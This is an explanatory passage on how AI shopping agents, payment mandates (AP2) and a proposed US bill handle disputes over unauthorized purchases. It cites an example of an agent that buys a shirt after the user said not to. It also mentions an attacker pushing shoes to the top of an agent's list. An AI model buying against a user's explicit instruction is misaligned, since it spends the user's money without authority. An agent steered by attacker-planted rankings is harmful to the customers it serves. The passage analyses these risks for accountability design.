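Accurate records don't always settle a dispute. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The agent company has a record of the instruction, the shop has a valid order and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction not to buy.

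A shop can accept an AI agent's order that breaks a restriction the user set that day, if the user gave the agent general access to the shop weeks earlier. The shop sees a valid access token and has no way to know about the new restriction. Luitel proposes that the agent company turn each request into specific limits, have the user approve them, and send them in signed form to the shop and the payment service, which would check them before each action.

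AP2's mandates do much of this for purchases, but only if the shop requires one. A shop that also accepts an ordinary login or a stored card would still sell the shirt without a mandate. AP2 also leaves others to decide how long companies must keep mandates and how customers can obtain them for a dispute.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would address part of the gap. It would generally require certain agents acting for users to record their actions in real time, and direct the standards agency NIST to identify or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent. Luitel points out that the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the records of the agent company, the shop and the payment service.

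Even a complete chain of evidence would sometimes favour the bank. Suppose a customer signed a mandate with a limit of $100. If the agent spent $140, the mandate shows that it had no authority for the purchase. But if the agent spent $95 on shoes that an attacker had pushed to the top of its list, the mandate shows that the purchase was within the limits the customer had approved.
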